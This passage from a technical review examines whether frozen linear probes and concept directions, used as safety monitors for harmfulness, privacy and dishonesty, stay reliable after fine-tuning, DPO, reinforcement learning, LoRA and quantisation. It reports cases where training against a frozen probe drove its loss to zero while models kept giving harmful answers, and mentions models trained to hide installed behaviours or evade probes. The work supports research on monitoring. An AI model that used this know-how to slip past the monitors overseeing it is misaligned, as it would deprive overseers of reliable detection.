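| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, native | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.819 |

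On ordinary facts in plain text, the frozen probes' scores fell little. On the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they still scored 1.000 after either kind of training. The perfect starting scores probably overstate how well the probes work, because they match the scores on the probes' own training data. When Nutter and colleagues trained probes on three kinds of statement and tested them on the fourth, the average score was 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama.

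The losses were larger with the PRISM-4 system prompt, and largest for Qwen on statements about whether a named person, company or object exists. That largest drop could mean that the probe had become outdated or that it correctly detected a change in the model. The model had certainly changed, since the unmodified Qwen, when asked directly, gave invented names about a 6% chance of being real, and the native version gave them about 60%. The same probe still scored about 0.98 on ordinary facts, so much of the drop probably reflects the model's confusion about which names are real.

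Some of it looks like drift in the probe, though. Between the unmodified and native versions of Qwen, the probe's average probability that real names were real fell from 76% to 60%, while its average for invented names rose only from 45% to 50%. The model's answers, by contrast, stayed near 91% for real names and rose sharply for invented ones. An auditor who relied on the probe's probabilities would have misjudged which beliefs had changed.

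More training can also raise a frozen probe's score. Nutter and colleagues trained the altered models further on example conversations to make them hide their installed behaviours. With one training method, the Qwen probe's AUC on names reached about 0.91 on both the grafted and native versions, higher than on the unmodified model.

Training on these documents is a narrow kind of continued pretraining, because they deliberately teach false things. It is weak evidence about a base model that a company trains further on medical or legal text, where the facts are mostly true but the vocabulary and style are new. For such a model, the Llama update suggests checking the probe's threshold even if its ranking of examples holds.

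### How early can a direction be extracted?

A direction extracted at the end of pretraining is much safer to reuse than one extracted midway. Probes from finished base models have ranked harmful prompts well on several successors. A probe from an early checkpoint may work on that checkpoint, but results from BERT and CrystalCoder suggest that the concept's direction could turn considerably before training ends. Steering vectors may need to be extracted even later than probes.

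Evidence is most limited for large models in the middle of pretraining. The 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints cover about 76 billion tokens, or 3% to 4% of the roughly 2.2 trillion used to train the final model. The truth results come mainly from tiny models, and the turning angles come from BERT.

A researcher could test when concept directions settle by fitting a probe at each of ten pretraining checkpoints from an open model series, then scoring each probe, without refitting, on every later checkpoint. This would give 45 results and need only one pass over the labelled prompts per checkpoint. Recording both the AUC and the false-positive rate at each probe's original threshold would show whether the ranking of prompts settles before the false-positive rate does.

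## Do probes survive reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning?

So far, preference training and reinforcement learning have usually affected frozen probes less than the supervised fine-tuning that comes first. The supervised stage also makes most of the changes that turn a base model into an assistant, so the order of training may matter as much as the method. At least one reinforcement-learning run badly degraded a frozen probe's performance, and a probe can become useless if developers train the model to lower the probe's score. The evidence covers models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

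### Why the methods might differ

Supervised fine-tuning usually teaches a model to imitate text it would not have written. If y* is the answer in the training data, each step moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(y*), which makes y* more probable, however unlikely it was before. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answer y earns a reward R(y), and the weights move in the direction

(R(y) − b) ∇ log p(y)

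where b is a baseline, often the average reward. Answers that score above the baseline become more probable and those below it less so. Training therefore reweights answers that the model already gives.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's output distribution far less than supervised fine-tuning, as measured by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another in bits. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 25% of attempts, and reinforcement learning makes it give only its own correct answers, in the same proportions as before. The divergence from the original model is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits for the whole answer. If supervised training instead makes it copy a stronger model whose text diverges from the original model's by only 0.3 bits per token, the divergence over a 1,000-token answer is 300 bits.

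When a model's output changes less, its activations will probably change less too, but this isn't guaranteed. Reinforcement learning can also change the output by much more than 2 bits. Without a penalty for diverging from the original model, it can make a model repeat a single answer.

DPO resembles both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. It often uses answers that other models wrote, but it trains on the contrast between two answers, so the effect of whatever they share largely cancels out. The gradient also shrinks once the model clearly favours the better answer.

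Results from OLMo 3 show that the source of the text can't be the whole explanation. According to an Alignment Forum post, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the supervised answers to a set of safety-relevant prompts. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers for DPO and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, so both stages used other models' text. Yet *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that OLMo's probe directions for signs of being tested moved substantially in the supervised stage and hardly at all afterwards.

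The post also suggests that DPO involves some imitation. OLMo 3 remarked more often that a prompt looked like a test after supervised training, then less often after DPO, even though the preferred answers contained more such remarks than the rejected ones. The likely explanation, according to the post, is that the preferred answers still contained fewer of these remarks than the answers used in supervised training.

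Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers could separate the effect of the training text from that of the algorithm. If frozen probes survived this as well as they survive reinforcement learning, the text would be the more likely cause.

### Reinforcement learning straight from a base model

Researchers can apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of training order. Tsatsos made this comparison in a preliminary run, using public checkpoints from SimpleRL-Zoo, one for each of the four base models. SimpleRL-Zoo trains base models on maths problems by reinforcement learning alone.

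On XSTest, the average cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after reinforcement learning was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. After reinforcement learning, the safety direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the original, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

The probe survived because the model had barely changed. Tsatsos says that these checkpoints therefore can't test whether a probe survives change, or support conclusions about reinforcement learning in general. The records of this run also don't show which of three available checkpoints it used for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on maths was also unlikely to change how a model represents short questions about violence or privacy.

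Tsatsos cites a similar finding from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025), where reinforcement learning changed between 5% and 30% of the parameters and left the rest nearly unchanged. But the share of changed parameters is a weak guide to whether a probe will still work, because a large change to a few weights that write along the probe's direction could do more damage than a tiny change to every weight.

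A second experiment had a very different result. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through training on a coding reward with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several of the model's answers to the same prompt against one another.

| Probe | Score on the base model | Score at the end of training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
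| Refit at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

The frozen probe's score fell at every successive checkpoint. Refitting the probe would have recovered about half of this drop, so training seems to have both moved the information and made it harder to read linearly. According to the study, however, the comparison doesn't separate the change into rotation and lost information.

Both experiments started from base models and used reinforcement learning, so the order of training can't explain why they disagree. The coding run may have trained its model harder. It may also have changed how the model tracks details in a prompt, which is close to what the probe detects, whereas maths training has little to do with harmful requests. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

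Developers seldom make small reasoning models by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek reported that, for small models, this may not match the performance of distillation, which is supervised training on a larger model's outputs. A frozen probe for a small reasoning model therefore usually has to survive long supervised training, regardless of how well it would survive reinforcement learning.

### One training stage at a time

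Chat models are usually trained with supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. Shire and Kim tested each step in OLMo-2 7B and the last two in Tulu 3, fitting a new harmfulness probe and threshold before every step. Reinforcement learning in both families uses automatically checkable answers. The table shows the false-positive rate after each step divided by the rate before it, for two thresholds, and the share of harmful prompts caught at the stricter threshold.

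| Training step | False positives, 1% threshold | False positives, 5% threshold | Harmful prompts caught, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2: base to supervised | 5.87 | 3.70 | 71.0% → 89.8% |
| OLMo-2: supervised to DPO | 1.05 | 1.01 | 82.9% → 83.7% |
| OLMo-2: DPO to final | 1.06 | 1.05 | 83.1% → 83.5% |
| Tulu 3: supervised to DPO | 0.78 | 0.63 | 82.5% → 77.8% |
| Tulu 3: DPO to final | 0.91 | 0.90 | 82.8% → 81.4% |

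AUC changed by no more than 0.003 in any row. The supervised step moved the operating point far more than any later step, but it also changed the input from plain text to a chat template, so the ratio of 5.87 does not measure the effect of supervised training alone.

The same study suggests that format isn't the whole cause. When Shire and Kim gave plain text to both the OLMo-2 base model and the final instruct model, the false-positive rate still rose 3.1-fold. Most of that rise probably came from the supervised stage, since the two later steps barely moved the threshold, but this inference combines two experiments that used different sets of prompts.

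DPO had a clearer effect in Tulu 3 than in OLMo-2. After DPO, the Tulu 3 probe flagged 37% fewer harmless prompts at the 5% threshold and caught about five fewer harmful prompts per hundred at the 1% threshold. Reinforcement learning moved the operating point by 10% or less in both families, which was the smallest shift of any stage in Tulu 3 and about the same as DPO's in OLMo-2.

Each row of the table starts with a new probe, so the table doesn't show how one base-model probe would perform across all the stages. *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous October 2026 study described by Shire and Kim, tested this in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. It compared frozen probes with probes refit at each checkpoint, using AUC and the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the gap was already there after the supervised stage, which agrees with the anonymous study of OLMo-3 and Apertus described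 earlier. But supervised training comes first in all these model families, so the studies' agreement doesn't settle whether the training method or the order of training is responsible.

### Stable probes and changing behaviour

A model's behaviour can change during a training stage that barely affects a frozen probe. In *probe based data attribution*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found that OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO training to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the training examples that a probe linked to this behaviour, then retraining, reduced the behaviour by 63%.

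Shire and Kim's harmfulness probe detected about as many harmful prompts after DPO as before it in the same model family. The probe classifies the request, while DPO changed the response, so a developer who took the probe's stability as a sign that safety training had held would have been wrong.

DPO can also reverse some of the effects of supervised training. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values increased during the supervised training of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and decreased during DPO. They predicted how DPO would change the model's values, without running it, by projecting activation differences on the DPO data onto directions for each value. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

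A developer might use the same calculation with a probe's weight vector to predict whether preference training will move a monitor's scores. Nobody seems to have tried this. The predicted direction could also be wrong, as it would have been for remarks about being tested in OLMo 3. The preferred answers contained more of these remarks, but DPO made them rarer.

### Refusal after three kinds of training

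The text a model learns from can matter more than whether the training method is supervised or preference-based. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. The first was supervised training on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts with answers. The second, reasoning-augmented training, used safety data in which a chain of reasoning precedes the decision to answer or refuse. The third was ORPO, a preference method that adds a penalty on rejected answers to the ordinary supervised loss.

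The first number in each table cell is the percentage of StrongREJECT attacks that got a harmful answer. The second is the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Base | Supervised | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
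| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues then computed a refusal direction at every layer of each model from 256 pairs of prompts. All three methods moved the direction away from the base model's and from one another's. In every family, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, a preference method, were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, which is also supervised.

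Some of the similarity between supervised training and ORPO is expected, because ORPO includes the supervised loss. The directions were still not interchangeable. The cosine between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in Gemma's later layers. If each model's refusals depended only on its own direction, ablating one model's direction would leave 36% to 48% of the refusal signal in the other, by the earlier formula 1 − γ².

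The best layer for reading refusal may change too. Nguyen and colleagues divided the length of each refusal direction by the average length of the activations at its layer. In Llama and Qwen, this ratio peaked in layers 22 to 30 after supervised training or ORPO and declined in later layers. After reasoning-augmented training, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. A layer that works well for probing one fine-tuned model could therefore work poorly for another, although a larger gap between class means doesn't always make the classes easier to separate.

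Nguyen and colleagues provide good evidence that training methods that all reduce harmful answers can produce different refusal directions, but their study doesn't rank supervised training against reinforcement learning. They didn't apply frozen probes, and they excluded reinforcement learning that generates new answers during training because those answers would make the comparison unequal. They also trained the ORPO models on a different dataset, with 11,179 prompts.

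### When the probe supplies the training signal

Developers can also use a probe to train the model, rewarding it for activations that the probe scores as harmless or honest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed by ablation.

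At each step, the model wrote answers and the probe gave every token a score z, where a positive score meant harmful. The researchers adjusted the model to reduce the average over tokens of

max(0, 1 + z)

plus a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary instructions. The probe's part of the loss reaches zero when every token scores −1 or less.

When the probe was frozen, its part of the loss went to zero, but the model kept giving harmful answers. The model's StrongREJECT score, where higher means more harmful, stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. For example, suppose the probe's weight vector has length 1 and a harmful token scores 2. Moving the token's activation 3 units against that vector lowers the score to -1 and brings the loss to zero. If the activation is 64 units long, this changes it by less than 5%, and the model needn't alter what it writes. The probe would then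 miss harmful answers because training against it had pushed their scores below its threshold.

Updating the probe after each step worked much better. The researchers kept training it on the current model's activations for the same labelled examples, so shifting activations past an old boundary no longer helped. Harmful answers became much less common, and the models kept at least 95% of their original performance on general tests at the checkpoints the researchers selected. With probes for dishonesty, the same procedure raised Qwen3-14B's score on the MASK honesty test from 0.47 to 0.63 using one linear probe and to 0.75 using 16.

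The trained models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts, and often answered a harmless version of the question instead. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses were garbled, especially from Mistral. Removing refusal directions from these models changed their StrongREJECT scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, whereas doing so in the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct raised its score from 0.09 to 0.76. A model can therefore become safer in a way that leaves its parent's refusal direction with little effect on its responses.

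The concepts remained detectable after all this training. The table shows the AUC of linear probes fitted from scratch.

| Model and concept | Before training | After training against one linear probe | After training against 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

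These scores come from held-out examples of the same kind as the probes' training data, so they don't show how well the probes would work on other kinds of data. They are a reason to refit a monitor after this kind of training, but not to keep using the old one.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a toxicity probe both in a supervised loss and to choose the preferred answers for DPO. DPO uses the probe less directly. The probe only ranks finished answers, so training can't push activations directly along the probe's weights. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* reports that its results on refit probes are consistent with Wehner and Fritz's. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to evade probes and succeeded against some probe designs.

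*grokking in multi probe dpo when the model learns something*, a blog post on probe-guided DPO, describes training Qwen3.6-27B for 200 steps to prefer answers that scored lower on two probes, one for hallucination and one for weak reasoning. The original probes' AUCs stayed at about 0.50 and 0.34, while the AUC of a fresh probe fitted at each checkpoint rose from 0.472 to 0.528. The post concludes that the model learned something along a direction the original probes couldn't detect, but its data don't support a claim that strong.

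But the original probes were no better than chance before training began, so the experiment can't show that DPO made them stale. The fresh probe also started below chance and ended barely above it. According to the post, the final score may be noise, and the tests of behaviour, with 25 examples per task, were too small to show whether the model had improved.

The post is more useful for a mistake it describes. At first, the loading code silently failed to apply the trained adapter, so every test used the original model and the probes gave identical scores at every checkpoint. This error would make a frozen probe look perfectly stable. Comparing the original and trained models' output scores on one input exposes it. The largest difference was 0.000 before the fix and 0.654 after it. Tsatsos's reinforcement-learning checkpoints don't have this problem, because their activations differed from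 the base models' by 0.6% to 1.8%.

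## What do low-rank adapters do to concept directions?

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) usually leave a concept readable in a model's activations but can shift its direction enough to degrade a frozen probe. In the largest benchmark, adapters lowered a frozen probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, while quantisation did so in fewer than 4%. Another study found much smaller losses of AUC, although false-positive rates at some layers rose more than tenfold. No experiment has shown why the two studies disagree about AUC. The evidence comes from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

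### Adding one direction to one layer

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

For an m × n matrix W, B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is small. The scaling constant α is fixed. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have about 131,000 in total. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Shire and Kim used this to check their set-up and found that each untrained adapter exactly reproduced the base model's activations at all 17 layers they examined.

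At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ. With the scaling constant folded into b, the layer's output for an input x becomes

W′x = Wx + (a·x)b

so the adapter adds the same direction b to every output, in an amount that depends on the input. If the layer writes directly to the residual stream and a probe with weights w reads the result, the probe's score becomes

s′ = s + (w·b)(a·x)

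The formula is exact if no earlier layer has changed x. A higher-rank adapter adds one such term for each column of B. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes a rank-one adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets adapters in language models the same way.

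If b is perpendicular to w, the score doesn't change. Otherwise, the effect depends on how a·x varies between prompts. The table uses the earlier example of a probe with a threshold of 2.33, whose scores have standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for harmless prompts and 2.5 for harmful ones. It assumes w·b = 0.3.

| Value of a·x | AUC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.96 | 1.0% | 57% |
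| 2 for every prompt | 0.96 | 4.2% | 78% |
| Varies at random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5 | 0.92 | 3.1% | 55% |
| 0 for harmless prompts, 2 for harmful ones | 0.99 | 1.0% | 78% |
| 0 for harmless prompts, −5 for harmful ones | 0.76 | 1.0% | 9% |

If a·x is constant, the result is the pure shift described earlier. If it depends on the class, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts widens or narrows. In the last row, the probe now misses 91% of harmful prompts, although its false-positive rate stays at 1%.

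The same algebra gives the effect on a difference-in-means direction r:

r′ = r + (a·x̄⁺ − a·x̄⁻)b

where x̄⁺ and x̄⁻ are the layer's average inputs for the two classes. If a·x has the same average in both classes, r stays put even though every activation has moved. Otherwise r turns towards b. If b is perpendicular to r and the added part is half as long as r, the direction turns by 27°.

Shire and Kim produced an almost pure shift in a real model. They trained rank-one adapters for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to shift a harmfulness probe's scores by a chosen amount. In at least 80% of 30 runs, the shift in the average score on harmless prompts was within a factor of 1.5 of the target, and AUC never changed by more than 0.01.

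Adapters trained for ordinary purposes can also add one main direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recorded the vectors an adapter added to one model component over 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine between any two vectors was nearly always close to 1 or −1. This doesn't show that a·x was constant, because the cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, and a value of −1 means the vectors point in opposite directions.

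### How a change spreads to later layers

A probe can read a layer well after the one that an adapter changed. Let M be the matrix of derivatives of the activation at the probe's layer with respect to the activation at the adapted layer. A small change (a·x)b arrives at the probe as roughly (a·x)Mb, and the score changes by

(w·Mb)(a·x)

An adapter can change the probe's score even if b is perpendicular to w, because the layers in between can map b to a vector with a component along w. M also differs between prompts, so a change along one direction in an early layer can become changes along many directions in a later layer across prompts.

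Suppose a neuron between the adapter and the probe adds 10 × max(0, z − 1) to the probe's score, where z is some other coordinate of the activation. The adapter raises z by 0.2 for every prompt. A prompt with z = 0.5 rises to 0.7, so the neuron stays off and the score doesn't change. A prompt with z = 0.9 rises to 1.1, which turns the neuron on and adds 1 to the score. The same shift in z therefore changes the score for only some prompts.

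Attention also spreads changes between tokens, so if an adapter alters the activations on a user's words, the final token's activations can change even when a·x is zero at that token. An adapter placed only after the probe's layer cannot change the probe's score on a fixed text. Someone who controls the fine-tuning could therefore protect a probe by adapting only later layers, though many adapters cover every layer.

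### Duan's benchmark

Duan used four monitors to test how often routine updates damage frozen probes in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness monitor detected harmful prompts, the privacy monitor detected personal information, and the high-stakes monitor separated matched synthetic prompts about high- and low-stakes situations. The "refusal-compliance" monitor separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones, so it predicted whether a request was unsafe, not whether the model refused it.

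For each monitor, Duan trained probes at six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24), using five random subsamples of the training data. Each probe then ran unchanged on up to twelve updated versions of its model:

- five kinds of quantisation
- three rank-16 LoRA adapters, for general instructions, refusals and removing personal information from text
- the same three adapters merged into the weights
- a safety adapter on a model stored in 4 bits (QLoRA).

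Three kinds of quantisation were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations (cells) of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample. Duan counted an AUC loss of at least 0.05 as a big drop and considered a probe unusable if its AUC was below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
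| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in weights, not from how the operator served it. Quantisation probably matters less because it is meant to preserve the original model's computations, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change them.

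The fine-tuning rates are less precise than the number of cells suggests. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four for each model, and many differ only in the layer or the random subsample. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats the cells as independent, so it is too narrow. In a separate check, the median AUC change varied by at most 0.024 across three safety adapters trained with different random seeds.

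Duan concludes that QLoRA is the most damaging update, but the QLoRA figure comes only from safety training, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training, so the two aren't directly comparable. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used the same refusal data for both methods. They trained probes on XSTest and averaged the change in AUC over Duan's six layers.

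| Model | Quantisation alone | LoRA, 256 / 512 examples | QLoRA, 256 / 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.036 to −0.023 | −0.097 / −0.080 | −0.093 / −0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.003 to −0.002 | −0.081 / −0.051 | −0.048 / −0.058 |

QLoRA was no worse than LoRA overall. Quantisation again had little effect in the larger model, and in the smaller one most of the loss came from a single layer.

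### Which monitors broke

The rates in Duan's study varied sevenfold between monitors.

| Monitor | Median AUC before update | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures include the quantised models, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. On the fine-tuned models alone, the privacy monitor had a big drop in 82% to 86% of cells, and the refusal-compliance monitor had one in 8% to 12%.

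AUC understates lost separation when it is near 1, which explains part of this gap. If scores are roughly normal, losing 30% of the separation lowers an AUC of 0.993 to about 0.957, which doesn't count as a big drop, and an AUC of 0.848 to 0.764, which does. But the median changes suggest that the privacy probes kept about 69% of their separation and the refusal-compliance probes about 92%, so the privacy monitor really was more fragile.

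One of the adapters was also trained to change how the models handle personal information, and it degraded the privacy probes most. Duan suggests that personal details may lie along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces, but doesn't test this. The refusal-compliance probes survived safety training fairly well, so training that targets a concept doesn't always break its probe.

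Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, recovering a median of 98% of the lost AUC. In those cases, fine-tuning had moved the information without erasing it. This is why Duan could predict many failures in advance and repair stale probes without labels, as described in a later section.

### Training data and the number of steps

Shire and Kim trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B on Alpaca and two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless. For each dataset, they tested a frozen harmfulness probe after 25, 100 and 400 training steps.

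The first number in each cell below is how far the average harmless prompt moved along the probe's weights at layer 12, in units of the activations' standard deviation. The second is the percentage-point change in the share of harmful prompts the probe catches at a threshold set for 1% false positives.

| Training data | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | −0.04 / +3.9 | −0.02 / +3.4 | −0.05 / +2.9 |
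| HH-harmless | 3.5 / +37.5 | 1.3 / +22.0 | 1.3 / +21.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2.1 / +27.4 | 0.8 / +10.5 | 1.2 / +19.0 |

With the safety adapters, the probe caught more harmful prompts because its scores rose in general, which also caused more false alarms. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 34 times its target with HH-harmless, 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.6 times with Alpaca. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side.

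Contrary to the prediction, more training didn't cause more damage. The error was largest after 25 steps for all three datasets, and the average activation had also moved furthest at that point. A short fine-tune is therefore no safer for a probe than a long one. The worst layer for the safety adapters was 14 or 18 after 25 steps but between 24 and 32 after longer training, so checking only one layer could be misleading about how the damage develops.

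Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much another run would differ. Some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the test set, but the pattern held after Shire and Kim removed 826 affected items. PKU-SafeRLHF, which had no overlap by the same count, also did much more damage than Alpaca.

### Why do the AUC results differ?

In Shire and Kim's nine adapters, the frozen probe's AUC fell by a median of 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. The largest fall was 0.047, just short of a big drop. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

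| | Duan | Shire and Kim's adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two chat models | One base model |
| Concept | Four monitors | Harmfulness |
| Input | Chat template | Plain text |
| Token | Last token of the prompt | Average over all tokens |
| Layer | Six fixed layers, all counted | Layer with the best AUC before the update |
| Regularisation | No strength given | Strength chosen on held-out prompts |
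| Training prompts per probe | At most 595 | 3,200 |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of concept, because Duan's median includes the fragile privacy monitor. Duan's harmfulness probes lost only 0.017 with the privacy adapter.

Layer choice seems to matter less than one might expect. Shire and Kim also applied Duan's criteria for a stale probe to layers they hadn't selected. Even among layers where the adapters had at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate, only 4.3% met the criteria. In nine comparisons covering seven public updates, 2 of 156 layer results met them.

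Token position is a stronger candidate. From OLMo-2's base model to its supervised fine-tune, AUC fell by 0.048 in Shire and Kim's last-token test, described earlier, but rose by 0.003 when they averaged over the user's words. The last-token test also changed the layer and regularisation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of token position.

A small training set and weak regularisation could also make a probe fragile. With fewer prompts than coordinates, many weight vectors separate the training data perfectly, and some rely heavily on low-variance directions, which made the probe fragile in the earlier two-coordinate example. Shire and Kim also had fewer prompts than coordinates, but they used much stronger regularisation than their software's default. With the default, the largest AUC loss at any layer on public updates rose from 0.106 to 0.157.

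Bakker and Louizos found losses as large as Duan's with similar models, the same six layers and their own adapters, so it is unlikely that Duan's adapters were unusually damaging. Because they copied much of Duan's design, their results can't show which part of it matters. They also found losses of 0.05 to 0.10 on XSTest, whose prompts gave Duan the most stable monitor. The XSTest results may differ because Bakker and Louizos report averages, which a few badly affected layers could pull down, while Duan reports medians, or because the adapters were trained on different data.

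Shire and Kim call the gap between their results and the other two studies unexplained, since none of their tests separates the effects of model, data, task and amount of training. A researcher could settle much of the question without training new adapters by saving activations from every token and layer of the existing models, then varying the token, layer, regularisation and number of training prompts one at a time.

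Duan's results are compatible with the large changes in false-positive rates that Shire and Kim found, because Duan didn't measure those rates at frozen thresholds. Duan also had at most about 150 negative test prompts per monitor, so a 1% rate would have meant only one or two false alarms.

### New dominant directions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the effects of adapters in the weights themselves. Their method was singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

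W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The layer multiplies the component of its input along vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ and writes the result along uᵢ. It amplifies the directions with the largest σᵢ the most.

After LoRA fine-tuning, some of a weight matrix's ten strongest output directions had a low cosine similarity with every output direction of the original matrix. These are called intruder dimensions. Models with all their weights fine-tuned almost never had any. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a version trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none.

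A low-rank update creates intruders more easily than full fine-tuning because it concentrates its change in a few directions. Suppose a matrix's largest singular value is 10. A change of strength 20 along one new output direction would dominate the matrix, but the same total change spread evenly over thousands of directions would hardly alter any of them. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives a rule for how strong an update must be to create an intruder in a given layer. The rule predicted the observed threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of layers, across 18 adapters and several kinds of model. Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

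Intruders also cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the strongest intruder in each matrix of a LLaMA2-7B mathematics model down to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the increase in loss on pretraining text that fine-tuning had caused, and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

*VeFA* (2025) argues against comparing individual singular vectors by cosine, because renumbering a network's neurons can change the cosines without changing what the network computes. It instead defines intruders by comparing whole subspaces, and it also links intruders to forgetting.

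None of these studies tested a frozen probe. An intruder with output direction b moves a probe's score only in proportion to w·b, where w is the probe's weight vector. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.012, so an intruder unrelated to the probe's concept might do little harm unless it is very strong. In Shire and Kim's safety adapters, the average shift had a cosine of 0.035 to 0.059 with the probe's weights, several times the random average, but they didn't check whether intruders caused it. Scaling down the intruders in those adapters and rerunning the frozen probe would test this.

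Probes also lack a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Duan tested only adapters, and Shire and Kim's public updates differ from their adapters in much more than the training method. LoRA could degrade a probe more than full fine-tuning does because it concentrates its changes, or less because it usually makes a model forget less.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter before training the next. Each task added new intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models got worse at earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did. They recommend keeping adapters separate instead of merging them in sequence. This would also let someone reusing a probe measure each adapter's effect against the same original model.

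## How does a reused probe fail without anyone noticing?

A frozen probe can keep ranking inputs correctly while its error rates move far from those its operator chose. Nothing crashes, because the old weights still have the right dimensions for the new activations and return a plausible score for every input. AUC, the measure researchers report most often, hardly changes. The best evidence comes from public models with at most 9 billion parameters.

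### Failing closed and failing open

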